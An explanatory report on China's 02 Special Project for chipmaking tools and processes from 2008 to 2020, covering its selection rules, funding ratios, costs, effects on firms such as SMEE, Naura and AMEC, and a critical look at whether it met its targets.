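# China's 02 Special Project for chipmaking equipment and processes (2008–2020)

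## What was the 02 Special Project, and how did it choose and pay for its work?

The 02 Special Project was a Chinese state research programme that ran from 2008 to 2020. It paid companies and research institutes to develop the machines, materials and production processes for making computer chips, at a time when Chinese chip factories imported almost all their machines. Its full name is the National Science and Technology Major Project for very-large-scale integrated circuit manufacturing equipment and complete processes. "02" is its number among the national major projects, a set of large research programmes that the government created under its 2006–2020 science and technology plan.

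### How a chip is made

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. Newer factories use wafers 300 mm across, called 12-inch wafers, while older factories use 8-inch ones. The factory builds many identical chips on each wafer, layer by layer, by repeating a fairly small set of operations.

To make a single layer, a deposition tool first lays a thin film over the whole wafer. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, on top of the film. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit drawing, to project the pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etcher removes the film left uncovered, usually with plasma (electrically charged gas). At other points in the cycle, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, a furnace heats the wafer to repair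 the resulting damage, and a polishing machine flattens the surface so the next pattern will be in focus. Cleaning tools run between the steps, and inspection tools detect stray particles and lines of the wrong width.

These machines have little in common, so mastering one helps a firm little with the others. The scanner is a precision optical instrument, the implanter is a small particle accelerator, and the polisher rubs the wafer with an abrasive slurry. Each class also includes many types. An etcher that shapes silicon, for example, is a different product from one that cuts through insulating layers. *面向“十五五”的半导体装备的挑战与机遇* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an article on the future of China's tool industry, counts nine classes and about 190 types of tool for work on the wafer. A production line for logic chips at the 28 nm node needs about 120 of these types, and one at 14 nm needs about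 140. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.)

Before 2008, by the same account, China had almost none of the key tools for 12-inch wafers and only a few prototypes for 8-inch ones. Companies building production lines there bought about 50% of their equipment from the United States, 20% from Europe (mostly lithography machines) and 30% from Japan and elsewhere. These shares must be rough, because they add up to 100% even though Chinese toolmakers sold 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) of equipment in 2008. Ye and colleagues also do not specify whether the shares are of machines or of spending. As the programme's chief engineer, Ye Tianchun may have had reason to describe the starting point as bleak, but the industry's low sales suggest that it was not much better than he described.

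### Origins, and a roadmap to 16 nm

China had tried to build a chip industry several times before, mostly by buying what it lacked. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) describes these attempts. By 1985, state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, but only one factory met its production targets. Project 908, in the 1990s, took eight years to get from proposal to production, and then made outdated chips on old equipment. Project 909 started on time, largely because its Japanese partner, NEC, copied the layout of an existing plant and sent its own engineers to staff the new one. It lost 700 million yuan in one year when the memory market turned down.

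The 2006–2020 plan added a programme for chipmaking machines. It named 16 major projects, including large aircraft. Ten civilian projects started in the 2006–2010 five-year period, according to “极大规模集成电路制造装备与成套工艺”专项实施管理办公室's *财务管理培训* (2013), a set of training slides from the 02 Special Project's own management office. Project 01 covered chip design and basic software, and 03 covered wireless networks.

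In 2006 planners also drew up a technology roadmap. They expected 16 nm chips to enter mass production in 2020 and used that to forecast the processes, tools and materials China would need, according to Ye (2019) in *集成电路器件工艺先导技术研究进展*. Ye thought the plan had been a little conservative, because development had sped up both abroad and in China.

The programme organised its process research around SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in two tiers. SMIC worked on the nodes it would produce next, and a group of institutes under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics explored the node after those. In 2009 SMIC was developing 65, 45 and 32 nm processes at once, while the institutes studied 22 nm. By 2011 SMIC had started on 28 nm and the institutes had moved on to 16/14 nm. The programme added flash memory in 2014.

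Several bodies shared responsibility for running 02. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the implementation plan for each major project. A general expert group gave technical direction, the Ministry of Finance approved project budgets, and the management office handled applications, audits and final acceptance. The industry ministry (工业和信息化部) was not in charge. Its funding rules list the major projects it led, and 02 is not among them. Unusually, Shanghai's finance bureau joined the management office in commissioning the final audit of each project, and took back unspent grant money "by the original channel", which suggests that central grants reached the projects through Shanghai's treasury.

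### The 2011 call for projects

The selection procedure is easiest to follow in the call for projects due to start in 2011, 专项实施管理办公室's *国家科技重大专项“极大规模集成电路制造装备及成套工艺”2011年项目指南*. It lists 37 projects in five groups: production tools, components and shared technology, manufacturing processes, packaging and testing, and materials. Each entry has a project number, a technical goal, a deadline and usually a formula for sharing the cost.

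The management office sent the guide to the industry and education ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and provincial science departments, which passed it to the companies and institutes under them. Applicants had to bid through a ministry or a provincial science department, which forwarded the bids with an official letter and a commitment to provide the local share of the money. The deadline was 24 May 2010. Experts working for the general expert group first screened the bids. A committee convened by the office then reviewed the bids that passed, looking twice at the most important ones, and the office picked a lead organisation for each project.

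Applicants had to be either Chinese-controlled companies registered in China or public institutions, such as research institutes and universities. A company needed registered capital of at least 10% of the grant it wanted. An organisation could normally lead at most two projects in the round. The office wanted products, so it required a company, or an institute run as a company, to lead nearly all the tool projects.

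The lead had to assemble a consortium of companies, universities, institutes and users. The users mattered most, because a toolmaker needs a factory willing to test an unproven machine. Most factories are reluctant to do this, since a bad tool can ruin wafers. The office therefore required tool projects to pass production-line verification, which meant a trial in a working chip factory and then certification by the customer. It also required the chipmakers paid to develop general-purpose processes under two projects, one at 65–45 nm and the other at 32–28 nm, to test Chinese tools on their lines.

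After the trial came sales. The office wrote a minimum number of machines into most of the tool projects:

| Tool | Node | Trial begins | Trial passed | Sales target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate etcher | 32–22 nm | 2013 | 2014 | at least 3 |
| Ultra-low-energy ion implanter | 45–22 nm | 2012 | 2013 | at least 2 |
| Copper-plating tool | 45–22 nm | 2012 | 2013 | 10–20 |
| Low-pressure deposition tool | 45–32 nm | 2013 | 2014 | at least 5 |
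| Resist coater and developer | 65–45 nm | 2012 | 2013 | at least 5 |

The winner of project 2011ZX02101, for example, had to develop a machine for etching gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. Around this node, chipmakers were changing the gate from silicon to metal and laying it over a new insulating material, so the etcher had to cut a stack of unfamiliar materials to a precise shape. The office asked for several specific advances, including a high-temperature electrostatic chuck, the plate that grips the wafer by electric charge. The machine's performance had to match that of advanced foreign models. The first machine was to start trials on a production line in 2013 and pass them in 2014, by which time the maker was to have sold at least three.

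Three sales would show that somebody trusted the machine enough to pay for it, but very little about whether the maker could build a viable business on it. That was perhaps the right requirement for a first product in a country with almost no 12-inch tools, but a project could meet it while barely reducing imports.

The list does not include a lithography scanner for making chips on the wafer. The guide covered only one batch of projects that the office had opened to competition, so the omission does not show that the programme neglected scanners. The list did include related work, such as the coater and developer, masks, precision optical parts and early research on photoresist for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced form of lithography.

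The guide's e-mail address for enquiries belonged to Sevenstar, a Beijing toolmaker and a predecessor of Naura, which is now China's largest maker of chip tools. The postal address was in a chip-design park in the city's Haidian district, and neither the guide nor the 2013 training slides identifies the organisation that hosted the management office. At least one person handling applications therefore used a mailbox at a company in the industry that the programme funded. This is a close link, but it is not evidence that Sevenstar ran the office or that anyone favoured the company, and the expert group and the review committee judged the applications. Applicants could ask the office to exclude up to two experts and one organisation from their review, though the form gave the reason as a conflict of academic views and did not mention commercial ties.

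The same small group has also written much of the programme's history. Zhang Guoming, one of the guide's three contacts, co-wrote the 2025 article with Ye.

### Who paid

A central government grant covered only part of a project. A provincial or city government and the company itself had to provide matching funds, in a ratio that the office set in advance. For the gate etcher the ratio was 1:1:1, so for each 100 million yuan from the central government, the local government and the company each had to add 100 million. Most of the manufacturing-process projects used 1:1:1.5, which raised the company's contribution to 150 million. The office did not explain the difference; presumably big chipmakers had more cash than toolmakers and expected to earn from a new process sooner.

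| Central : local : company | Where it applied | Local (million yuan) | Company (million yuan) | Total for each 100 million of central grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | most tools and materials, 2011 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 : 1 : 1.5 | most processes, 2011 | 100 | 150 | 350 |
| 1 : 1 : 0.5 | some inspection tools and software, 2011 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | one process for miniature sensors, 2011 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
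| 1 : 0.5 : 1 | most projects, 2013 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

These were conditions for applying, and the Ministry of Finance settled the sums afterwards. But to apply, a toolmaker still needed a local government willing to match the central money, which probably helped firms in rich cities. By the 2013 round the office had halved the usual local share, according to *“极大规模集成电路制造装备及成套工艺”国家科技重大专项2013年度课题申报指南* (2012). Seven of the ten projects in that call had the new 1:0.5:1 ratio of central, local and company money. Research further from the market got easier terms. The project on 16/14 nm technology required no company money, and one on growing gallium nitride on silicon used only central money.

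Most grants came in instalments as the work went on. For six of the 37 projects in the 2011 guide, the office approved the project but paid the subsidy only after seeing the results, so the company carried the risk until then.

The rules for spending the money were strict, at least on paper. According to the management office's training slides, each recipient had to keep central, local and company money in separate accounts. Recipients generally could not use central money to buy or build production equipment, so a grant could fund the development of an etcher but was not supposed to pay for equipping a factory with etchers. Auditors checked projects midway and again at the end, when reviewers scored the finances out of 100. A score of 80 or more passed, and a recipient that scored between 60 and 80 had a short time to fix the problems. A project could not pass if a company had not paid in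 the money it had promised. An organisation that failed could not apply to any national major project for five years.

### What the programme cost

The government does not appear to have published a total budget for the 02 Special Project, though the project must have had one. Under the science ministry's instructions for drafting annual budgets (科技部, *国家科技重大专项（民口）分年度概算编制指南*), the bodies leading each civilian major project worked from stage budgets in the plan that the State Council had approved. The calls for projects and the finance training contain no programme-wide sum, and the estimates in circulation measure other things.

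The closest scholarly estimate covers all central and local government spending on the chip industry, of which the 02 Special Project was only one part. VerWey cites the political scientist Douglas Fuller's figure of about 100 billion yuan for each five-year plan in the years before 2014, but gives no breakdown from which to work out the project's share.

In *The Chinese Government's Financial Support for the Semiconductor Industry*, Ito used company accounts to add up the government subsidies that 140 listed companies reported. The total rose from 2.65 billion yuan in 2015 to 11.65 billion in 2020. These figures record money the companies actually received, but the sample excludes unlisted firms and includes several large makers of solar panels and LEDs, and the subsidies come from many different schemes. Ito warns that a complete picture of Chinese subsidies is hard to get.

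*上海市财政项目支出绩效评价报告* (2018), an evaluation done for the city of Shanghai by the accounting firm 上海中佳永信会计师事务所, gives no total for the 02 Special Project. It covers 126 projects that received about 303 million yuan from 2014 to 2016 from Shanghai's own fund for the chip and electronics industry. Much of that money went to chip designers and software firms.

The Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, raised the largest sums. The state set it up in 2014, six years after the programme began. Its first round raised 138.7 billion yuan and its third, which came after the programme ended, raised 344 billion, Fortune (2024) reported. The second round, in 2019, raised 204 billion, according to Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0*.

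The Big Fund also differs from the 02 Project in that it buys shares in companies, which it can sell later, perhaps at a profit. In the first round, the Ministry of Finance held about 37% of the fund itself, more than an arm of the China Development Bank or the state tobacco company. An 02 grant paid for a defined piece of research without buying shares, and the recipient had to return any unspent money. US officials argue that the fund's investments are partly subsidies too. They may be right, but that would not make the fund's 138.7 billion yuan part of the 02 Project's cost. The two are easy to confuse because some companies received both kinds of money.

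Local funds cause similar confusion. VerWey first credits the Big Fund with $150 billion from central and provincial governments, but later reports an industry estimate in which $150 billion was the goal for national and local funds combined. By that estimate, the national fund had secured about $21 billion by 2017, and separate provincial and city funds had secured more than $80 billion.

ChinaTalk's *China’s SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* describes China's total public spending on chips as a still unanswered question. Even a reliable figure for the 02 Special Project's central grants could be misread, because at the ratios in the 2011 guide, a project's full budget was between two and three and a half times its central grant wherever matching applied. Anyone who quotes a cost for the programme therefore has to specify whose money it includes.

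## What did the programme do for SMEE, Naura, AMEC and the materials makers?

SMEE, AMEC and the two companies that merged to form Naura all existed before 2008, so the 02 Special Project did not create them. It is harder to tell whether the programme kept them in business when nobody else would fund them or added to what investors and customers were already spending, because few published figures isolate its grants. AMEC's accounts are the most useful, though even they combine grants from every level of government.

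### SMEE and the lithography scanner

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) began in 2002 as a state-backed attempt to build a Chinese lithography scanner. The science ministry funded its early work through the 863 Programme, an older research scheme. When the 02 Special Project began, SMEE had a prototype but no scanner that a chip factory would buy for production.

The finest line a scanner can print is roughly k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that depends on the process. An argon fluoride laser emits light at 193 nm. With an aperture of 0.75 and a k of 0.35, the scanner can print lines of about 90 nm. Filling the gap between lens and wafer with water, a technique called immersion, allows an aperture of 1.35. Lowering k to 0.28 as well reduces the limit to about 40 nm. That is enough for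 the 28 nm node, whose name no longer matches the width of its lines.

A company cannot make an advanced lithography machine by improving one part. The laser must emit an extremely narrow band of wavelengths, because the lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different depth. The lens needs many large elements, each polished to within nanometres of its intended shape. The wafer stage beneath the lens must accelerate rapidly, then move in step with the mask to within a few nanometres. This work requires laser physicists, optical polishers and motion-control specialists. Even ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, relies on Zeiss for its lenses.

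China had no equivalent suppliers, so the programme gave the main parts to separate teams and left SMEE to put the machine together:

| Part | Main team |
|---|---|
| Laser | Academy of Opto-Electronics, Chinese Academy of Sciences; later its spin-off RSLaser |
| Projection lens | Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics |
| Illumination optics | Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics |
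| Wafer stage | Tsinghua University; later its spin-off U-Precision |
| Immersion system | Zhejiang University |

Sharing out the work this way was sensible, but it tied SMEE's schedule to the slowest team. A preliminary project on immersion passed its acceptance review in 2017, and the prototype 90 nm scanner passed expert testing in 2018, ten years after the programme began. In 2020, SMEE was still working on an immersion scanner for 28 nm, and no chipmaker is known to have used its 90 nm machine for volume production by then. SMEE did sell simpler lithography machines for chip packaging, where the lines are far wider.

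SMEE is the clearest case of a company that state money kept going, although it had not listed its shares by 2020 and so had no prospectus showing its grants. Chipmakers could buy better scanners from ASML or Nikon, and private investors had little reason to fund a machine several generations behind. The programme kept SMEE's teams working but did not give chip factories a scanner they could use.

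### Extreme ultraviolet research

The programme also paid for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner must work in a vacuum and use mirrors with dozens of very thin reflective layers. The Changchun institute led the main project, working with other institutes and universities.

In June 2017 experts tested the results on site before the formal acceptance review. The team had built a two-mirror projection system with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm. Wavefront error measures how far the optics distort the light. By a common rule, an optical system gives a nearly perfect image if this error is less than a fourteenth of the wavelength, or about 0.96 nm here. The team had also built an exposure rig that printed 32 nm lines in photoresist.

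The rig was a laboratory instrument. A production scanner has six projection mirrors, a light source of around 250 watts, and stages that can handle more than a hundred wafers an hour in a vacuum. The project gave China people who could make and measure the mirrors, which is probably the hardest skill to buy abroad, but most of the machine still had to be developed.

### Naura

Naura came from two Beijing companies with the same state-owned parent. Sevenstar made furnaces, cleaning tools and electronic components. North Microelectronics, founded in 2001, made plasma etchers and had also received money from the 863 Programme. Sevenstar bought North Microelectronics in 2016, and the combined group was renamed Naura in 2017.

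North Microelectronics and Sevenstar both won 02 projects before they merged. In the 2011 call, the gate etcher appears to have gone to North Microelectronics and the low-pressure deposition tool to Sevenstar. The merger therefore brought several lines of programme-funded work under one owner.

By the end of the programme, Naura was selling much of that range. Its 2021 reply to China's securities regulator, written to support a share sale, listed etchers, two families of deposition tool, oxidation and annealing furnaces and cleaning tools as products it sold in volume. According to the reply, Chinese factories with mature processes were placing bulk or repeat orders, while Naura still only expected volume sales to advanced lines. Its equipment sales rose from 2.52 billion yuan in 2018 to 4.87 billion in 2020, but those figures include machines for solar panels, LEDs, displays and batteries.

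Naura spent 886 million yuan on research in 2018, 1,137 million in 2019 and 1,608 million in 2020, or about 27% of its revenue. It did not tell the regulator how much of this came from grants. At the end of 2020 it was carrying 2.03 billion yuan of development work as an asset, and it reclassified a project as finished only after an outside acceptance audit. State research projects normally end with such an audit, so grants probably paid for some of the work.

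By then Naura could also raise large sums from shareholders. A share sale in 2019 brought in 1.98 billion yuan after costs, of which the company assigned 1.76 billion to advanced chip tools. Its research budget was still small compared with those of its competitors, at about $246 million in 2020 against $2.23 billion at Applied Materials, the largest US toolmaker.

Neither of Naura's predecessors depended on the programme for its existence, and their state-owned parent might well have rescued them if they had struggled. The programme probably helped them develop a wider range of tools. Naura told the regulator that an advanced tool often takes five to seven years to develop, and a small company can rarely afford to develop half a dozen at once. It is unclear how many Naura would have attempted without grants.

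### AMEC

Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment), worked at Intel from 1984 to 1986 and led etcher development at Lam Research, a US toolmaker, until 1991. He then spent 13 years at Applied Materials, where he ran the etching division. According to AMEC's prospectus (2019), the company began in Shanghai in 2004 with $20 million of registered capital, of which $13 million was cash and the rest patents. It had introduced its first etcher by the end of 2007, before the programme began.

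That machine was a dielectric etcher, which cuts holes and trenches through insulating layers. It makes plasma between two parallel plates and uses separate radio frequencies to control how many ions hit the wafer and how hard. North Microelectronics concentrated on etching silicon, so for some years it barely competed with AMEC. AMEC started work on silicon etchers in 2012.

AMEC had taken on five national major projects by 2019. Four, all for plasma etchers, were finished, and the company stated that the fifth had met its technical targets two years early. It also reported its government grants:

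| Million yuan | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 610 | 972 | 1,639 |
| Research spending | 302 | 330 | 404 |
| Government grants counted in profit | 116 | 117 | 170 |
| Grants as a share of research spending | 38% | 35% | 42% |
| Net profit | −239 | 30 | 91 |

Over the three years, grants came to 39% of research spending. This figure is best read as an upper limit on the programme's share, since the grants came from local as well as national schemes. It is also rough, because a company may receive a grant in one year and count it in profit in another. AMEC counted a further 119 million yuan of grants in profit in 2019 and 124 million in the first half of 2020, according to figures in the China Securities Journal (2020).

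The grants exceeded AMEC's net profit in both 2017 and 2018, and its operations consumed cash in 2016 and 2017. But investors had also been covering its losses for years. In November 2015, US venture funds and companies, including Lightspeed, Redpoint, Goldman Sachs and Qualcomm, held about 36% of its parent company on a fully converted basis. Chinese state investors held about 35%, and founders and staff held 24%.

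These holdings make it hard to see how AMEC met the rule on Chinese control, at least as it stood in the 2011 call. AMEC was registered in Shanghai as a wholly foreign-owned company, and until 2016 a Cayman Islands company owned all of it. Officials may have judged control by who owned and ran the Cayman company, but state investors held well short of a majority in 2015, and several senior staff, including Yin, were foreign citizens. The rules may have been looser when AMEC won its first projects, or officials may have made an exception for the best etching team they could find.

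In 2016 AMEC began to reorganise for a listing in China. It bought out several of its US funds and raised new money at home. By 2019 its two largest shareholders were a Shanghai state venture company (20.0%) and a subsidiary of the Big Fund (19.4%). AMEC declared that it had no controlling shareholder.

AMEC's customers are better evidence of its machines' quality than its project reports. By the end of 2018 AMEC had more than 1,100 processing stations on over 40 production lines in China and abroad. (One machine can hold several stations, so the number of machines was smaller.) AMEC stated in its prospectus that its etchers were in use on 7 nm and 5 nm lines, which only foreign chipmakers had at that time. A month later, *国产半导体设备的最强音* (China Merchants Securities, 2019) said more cautiously that customers on those lines were still verifying the machines. Either way, a leading foreign chipmaker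 with no duty to help Chinese industry had let a Chinese etcher onto its most advanced line.

AMEC still had only about 1.4% of the world market for its main type of etcher. It won about 15% of the etcher business at three Chinese factories that had recently held public tenders, according to *国内半导体设备龙头，未来研发+并购瞄准世界龙头* (2019), a stockbroker's note. Much of its growth came from machines for making LEDs, which rose from 3% of its sales in 2016 to 51% in 2018.

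In 2015 the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on exporting plasma etchers to China. AMEC attributes this to its own ability to make comparable machines in quantity.

The programme added to the expertise AMEC's founders had brought from the United States and the money investors had put into its first product. The grants then let the loss-making company do more research than its sales could support, and perhaps helped it through 2016 and 2017.

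### Materials makers

Chipmakers are as wary of new materials as of new machines. A bad batch of polishing slurry can scratch every wafer it touches, so they test a new slurry for each polishing step where they might use it.

Anji, a Shanghai company, led two programme projects on polishing materials, the first for 90–65 nm and the second for 45–28 nm. It depended heavily on SMIC, the chipmaker at the centre of the programme's process research, which accounted for 66% of its sales in 2016 and 60% in 2018, according to Anji's draft prospectus (2019). Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was also among its top five customers, so not all of Anji's sales were to companies with a political reason to buy.

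The programme probably helped Anji more by connecting it with SMIC than by paying for its research, although SMIC might have tested a cheaper local slurry without the programme. Anji still bought its main ingredient, fine silica particles, mostly from Japanese and other foreign suppliers. Like AMEC, Anji had a Cayman Islands parent, which owned 57% of it in 2019. AMEC may therefore not have been the only exception to the rule on Chinese control.

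Konfoong Materials, in Ningbo, makes sputtering targets, which are discs of very pure metal. A deposition tool bombards them with ions, knocking off atoms that settle on the wafer as a film. Its founder, Yao Lijun, had worked for Honeywell, one of the main foreign suppliers, and set up the company in 2005. The 863 Programme and then 02 supported its research, though, as with AMEC, the expertise predated the programme's money. By the time Konfoong listed in 2017, it was supplying both SMIC and TSMC.

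Zing Semiconductor, which makes silicon wafers, started in Shanghai in 2014, when China imported nearly all its 12-inch wafers. It led the programme's project to make them for 40–28 nm chips. Chip factories usually use a new supplier's wafers to check their machines first, and build chips on them only after further trials. Zing began selling in volume in 2018. The state was involved almost from the start, through the research project and the Big Fund's stake in Zing's parent company. Of the three materials makers, Zing comes closest to being a creation of the state, though the Big Fund may deserve as much credit as 02.

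### Piotech and Hwatsing

Two younger toolmakers grew directly out of public research. One was Piotech, which engineers returning from the United States founded in Shenyang in 2010 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It makes tools that use plasma to deposit films at lower temperatures. By mid-2016, a programme-funded tool of this kind for 12-inch wafers had passed production-line verification. Its maker had sold seven and delivered five, for 30% less than similar foreign machines, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology in *Production of 12-inch PECVD Equipment localized in China*. The ministry did not name the maker, which was probably Piotech.

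Despite those sales, Piotech lost 47 million yuan in 2018 and relied on outside shareholders, including AMEC and the Big Fund, which held 35%.

Hwatsing makes polishing machines. Researchers at Tsinghua University had worked on the technology since 2000, and in 2013 the university's holding company and the Tianjin city government set up Hwatsing to sell it. The company built China's first 12-inch polishing machine and later supplied the chipmakers SMIC and Yangtze Memory.

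"Seeding" fits these two better than AMEC or Naura, because they started after the programme did, with research from public institutions and no established product. But the programme was one of several public backers, and Tsinghua had already been working on polishing for eight years when the programme began.

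## Did the programme meet its targets?

Chinese chipmakers reached the programme's best-known target, for production processes, slightly early. The results for tools and materials were weaker. By 2019 Chinese companies could supply a respectable range of both, but chip factories still imported most of what they needed.

### Processes

The 2006 roadmap set a target of volume production of 16 nm chips in 2020. SMIC met it a few months early, though in tiny quantities. According to its financial results, the company began volume production of 14 nm chips, which are much the same generation as other companies' 16 nm chips, in the second half of 2019. They brought in about 1% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of that year. Ye's 2019 article on process research is less clear, describing 14 nm as still in development in one passage and as already in production in another.

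The programme was late against other dates. In the 2011 call for projects, its management office, 专项实施管理办公室, asked for at least five products in volume production on a 32–28 nm process by 2014. Phones containing SMIC's 28 nm chips went on sale in 2015. In May 2017 programme officials expected 14 nm tools, processes and materials to be in full commercial use by 2018, according to a trade newsletter, 北京太阳谷咨询有限公司's *高端装备半月刊(总第 120 期)* (2017).

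SMIC also did not gain much on the leaders. TSMC brought 28 nm chips to market in 2011, as VerWey notes in a second paper on Chinese chip policy, and 16 nm chips in 2015. SMIC was about four years behind at both nodes. Not falling further behind was still an achievement, given how quickly Project 908's chips had become outdated.

Ye has described the progress up to 2017 as five generations, starting from 130 nm before 2008. This seems to understate the starting point, because SMIC was already selling some chips made at 90 nm by 2007.

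A Chinese process can also run mainly on foreign machines. SMIC develops the recipe, which sets the order of the steps, the gases, the temperatures and so on. In January 2019 Ye reported that six types of Chinese tool, including dielectric etchers and some deposition tools, were in trials on a 14 nm line. SMIC started volume production later that year, so it almost certainly equipped most of the line with imports.

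Yangtze Memory developed a new flash memory design called Xtacking. The company makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together. Ye called it the first important new chip architecture from a Chinese company. But Ye estimated that Chinese tools could handle only about 15–25% of the process for making memory chips.

### Tools and materials

Ye's description of the 2006 roadmap includes no percentage target for tools or materials, so there is nothing to measure the overall results against. The talk published in January 2019 has the fullest set of results:

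| | Kinds verified and on sale | Type coverage | Localisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for chip factories | 20 | 31.1% | 13%, in new lines |
| Tools for advanced packaging | 17 | about 80% | about 80% |
| Materials for chip factories | 103 | 25% | 20% |

Type coverage is the share of the necessary kinds of tool or material that Chinese suppliers can provide. The localisation rate is the share of the tools or materials used in factories that comes from those suppliers. Ye did not define the denominators or say whether the localisation rates are based on units or money.

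Twenty is not 31.1% of any whole number, so Ye must have calculated the coverage from a different list or given some types more weight than others. The 2025 article that Ye co-wrote puts the number of tool types on a 28 nm line at about 120, of which twenty would be only 17%. Ye was probably using a shorter list of "key" tools in 2019, but did not publish it.

Even with perfect definitions, type coverage can be much higher than the share of machines bought from Chinese suppliers. Suppose a factory needs 100 machines of ten types, and Chinese companies make three of the types. Type coverage is 30%. The factory needs 40 machines of those three types, but its managers are cautious and buy only ten of them from Chinese suppliers. The localisation rate is then 10% by units. If the Chinese machines cost $2 million each and the other 90 cost $4 million on average, the rate is only about 5% by spending.

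A Chinese machine for chemical vapour deposition, the family of tools that Piotech makes, had passed production-line verification by 2016. But Chinese companies won less than 5% of the orders when four factory projects bought more than 900 of these tools, according to a stockbroker's count of tenders, *半导体设备国产化专题十* (2021). Their share was higher in etching (over 20% of more than 600 machines) and heat treatment (about 23% of more than 500).

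Across those three categories, the Chinese share is roughly 14% by units. This is close to Ye's 13%, so Ye may also have been counting machines. The match could also be a coincidence, since the broker's count leaves out some important tools, such as lithography scanners, and may include tenders from after the talk.

Toolmakers' priorities were part of the problem. 陈 (2018) reported that many of them were "capturing hills and planting flags", meaning that they rushed into kinds of equipment no Chinese company had yet developed and did not work closely enough with the factories that would use it. Ye defended the strategy but thought it had to change as the industry grew. The programme may have encouraged this approach, because a toolmaker could meet most of the sales targets in the 2011 call by selling a few machines.

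Packaging was probably the programme's clearest commercial success, though it was also the easier problem, with wider lines and less demanding machines. A company in Suzhou, China Wafer Level CSP, built a 12-inch packaging line for image sensors with 80% Chinese equipment, and SMEE had more than 80% of the Chinese market for one type of packaging lithography machine, according to 陈. Ye estimated that buying Chinese tools cut packaging companies' equipment costs by at least 30%.

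Domestic supply of materials improved from a very low base. Ye put China's dependence on imported materials for 8-inch and 12-inch wafers at almost 100% before 2008, so a localisation rate of 20% would be a real change. But materials range from bulk chemicals to photoresist, and localisation rates can differ widely among them, so an average is a poor guide to progress on the materials that are hardest to replace.

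### How far to trust the figures

Most of these numbers come from Ye, who had spent a decade running the programme's technical work. They may still be right, and some are unflattering, but the running totals are hard to reconcile. In May 2017 Ye said more than 30 advanced tools had passed their factory trials. In February 2018 Chen counted 16 for 12-inch chip factories and 29 for packaging and testing. A year later Ye's totals were 20 and 17. A tool that has passed its trials should stay in the count, so the drop from 29 to 17 presumably means Ye was counting only tools for advanced packaging.

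"Verified" is also a modest standard. A customer may have approved the tool for only one step in one factory, and approval does not guarantee further orders.

Outside estimates of the localisation rate are inconclusive. Ping An Securities (2021), a stockbroker, put it at 8% for chipmaking tools in 2019 and 18.8% for semiconductor equipment as a whole. The 8% could be consistent with Ye's 13% if the 8% is a share of spending and the 13% a share of machines, since Chinese tools tend to be cheaper. 陈 gives 11% for Chinese suppliers' share of the home market in 2016, also without a clear definition. Because the 11%, 13% and 8% figures may not measure the same thing, they are not good evidence of a rise followed by a fall.

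### Four projects from the 2011 call

The goals for individual projects are easier to test than the averages, at least where the outcome is known.

| Tool | Target | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gate etcher | Pass trial in 2014; sell at least 3 | A Naura etcher had passed by early 2018; model unknown |
| Ultra-low-energy ion implanter | Pass trial in 2013; sell at least 2 by 2014 | A Zhongkexin implanter had passed by early 2018; model and sales unknown |
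| Resist coater and developer | Pass trial in 2013; sell at least 5 | First machines for work on the wafer apparently entered trials in 2018 |
| Copper-plating tool | Pass trial in 2013; sell 10–20 | ACM launched its tool for work on the wafer in 2019 |

The gate etcher probably met its sales target eventually. Naura was the fifth-largest supplier in the broker's count of more than 600 etchers, so it had sold far more than three etchers, though not necessarily gate etchers. It is unclear whether its gate etcher passed in 2014.

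Less is known about the implanter. 陈 named Zhongkexin's implanter among the tools that had passed their trials and gone into volume sales. Zhongkexin is part of CETC, a state-owned electronics group. But factories use several types of implanter, and this may not have been the ultra-low-energy machine that the office asked for.

The coater-developer was about five years late. Kingsemi, a company in Shenyang, was making these machines for packaging, where the demands are lower. Its total sales in 2015 were only 59 million yuan, according to the tool-industry study *集成电路装备产业的全球竞争格局与我国竞争态势分析* (Fu and Quan, 2017). Early in 2018, Chen (陈) still listed coaters and developers only among packaging tools.

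Copper plating was later still. By 2021, the only Chinese supplier was ACM, a US-listed company that makes its tools in Shanghai. The target of selling 10–20 machines also looks unrealistic in hindsight. The four factory projects in the broker's count bought fewer than 30 copper-plating machines between them, so a supplier starting with no sales would have had to win at least a third of those orders.

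Two of these four projects clearly missed their dates by years, and there is no public evidence that either of the others was on time. A late tool can still become a good one, however, and four projects out of 37 are too few to give a success rate for the programme.

### Patents

Ye also credited the programme with 25,138 of the 43,292 invention patent applications that companies filed while it was running. That is 58%, although in the same talk Ye put the programme's share of companies' new patents at 50%. These figures count applications, not granted patents, and funded companies had a reason to link their patents to the project.

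Some of the researchers were also working to produce patents. In the 2019 article, Ye explains that the institutes studying 22–14 nm processes first mapped existing patents to find gaps. They sometimes drafted patents before doing the research to find out which ideas worked. This is sensible for a latecomer, because patents give a company bargaining power when a foreign rival accuses it of copying. But it makes the patent total a poor measure of technical progress.

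The results of that research are better evidence. The institutes obtained 435 patents, 192 of them in the United States. Chipmakers including IBM, TSMC and Samsung cited the lead institute's patents on gates and three-dimensional transistors about 800 times. Ye reported that SMIC and another chipmaker, XMC, had used several of the inventions, but did not say how much difference they made.

Raw patent counts can be a poor measure of progress, as lithography shows. Fu and Quan found 5,436 patent applications for lithography equipment in China, more than for any other class of tool except etchers, but SMEE still had no scanner in volume production.

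### Critics outside and inside the programme

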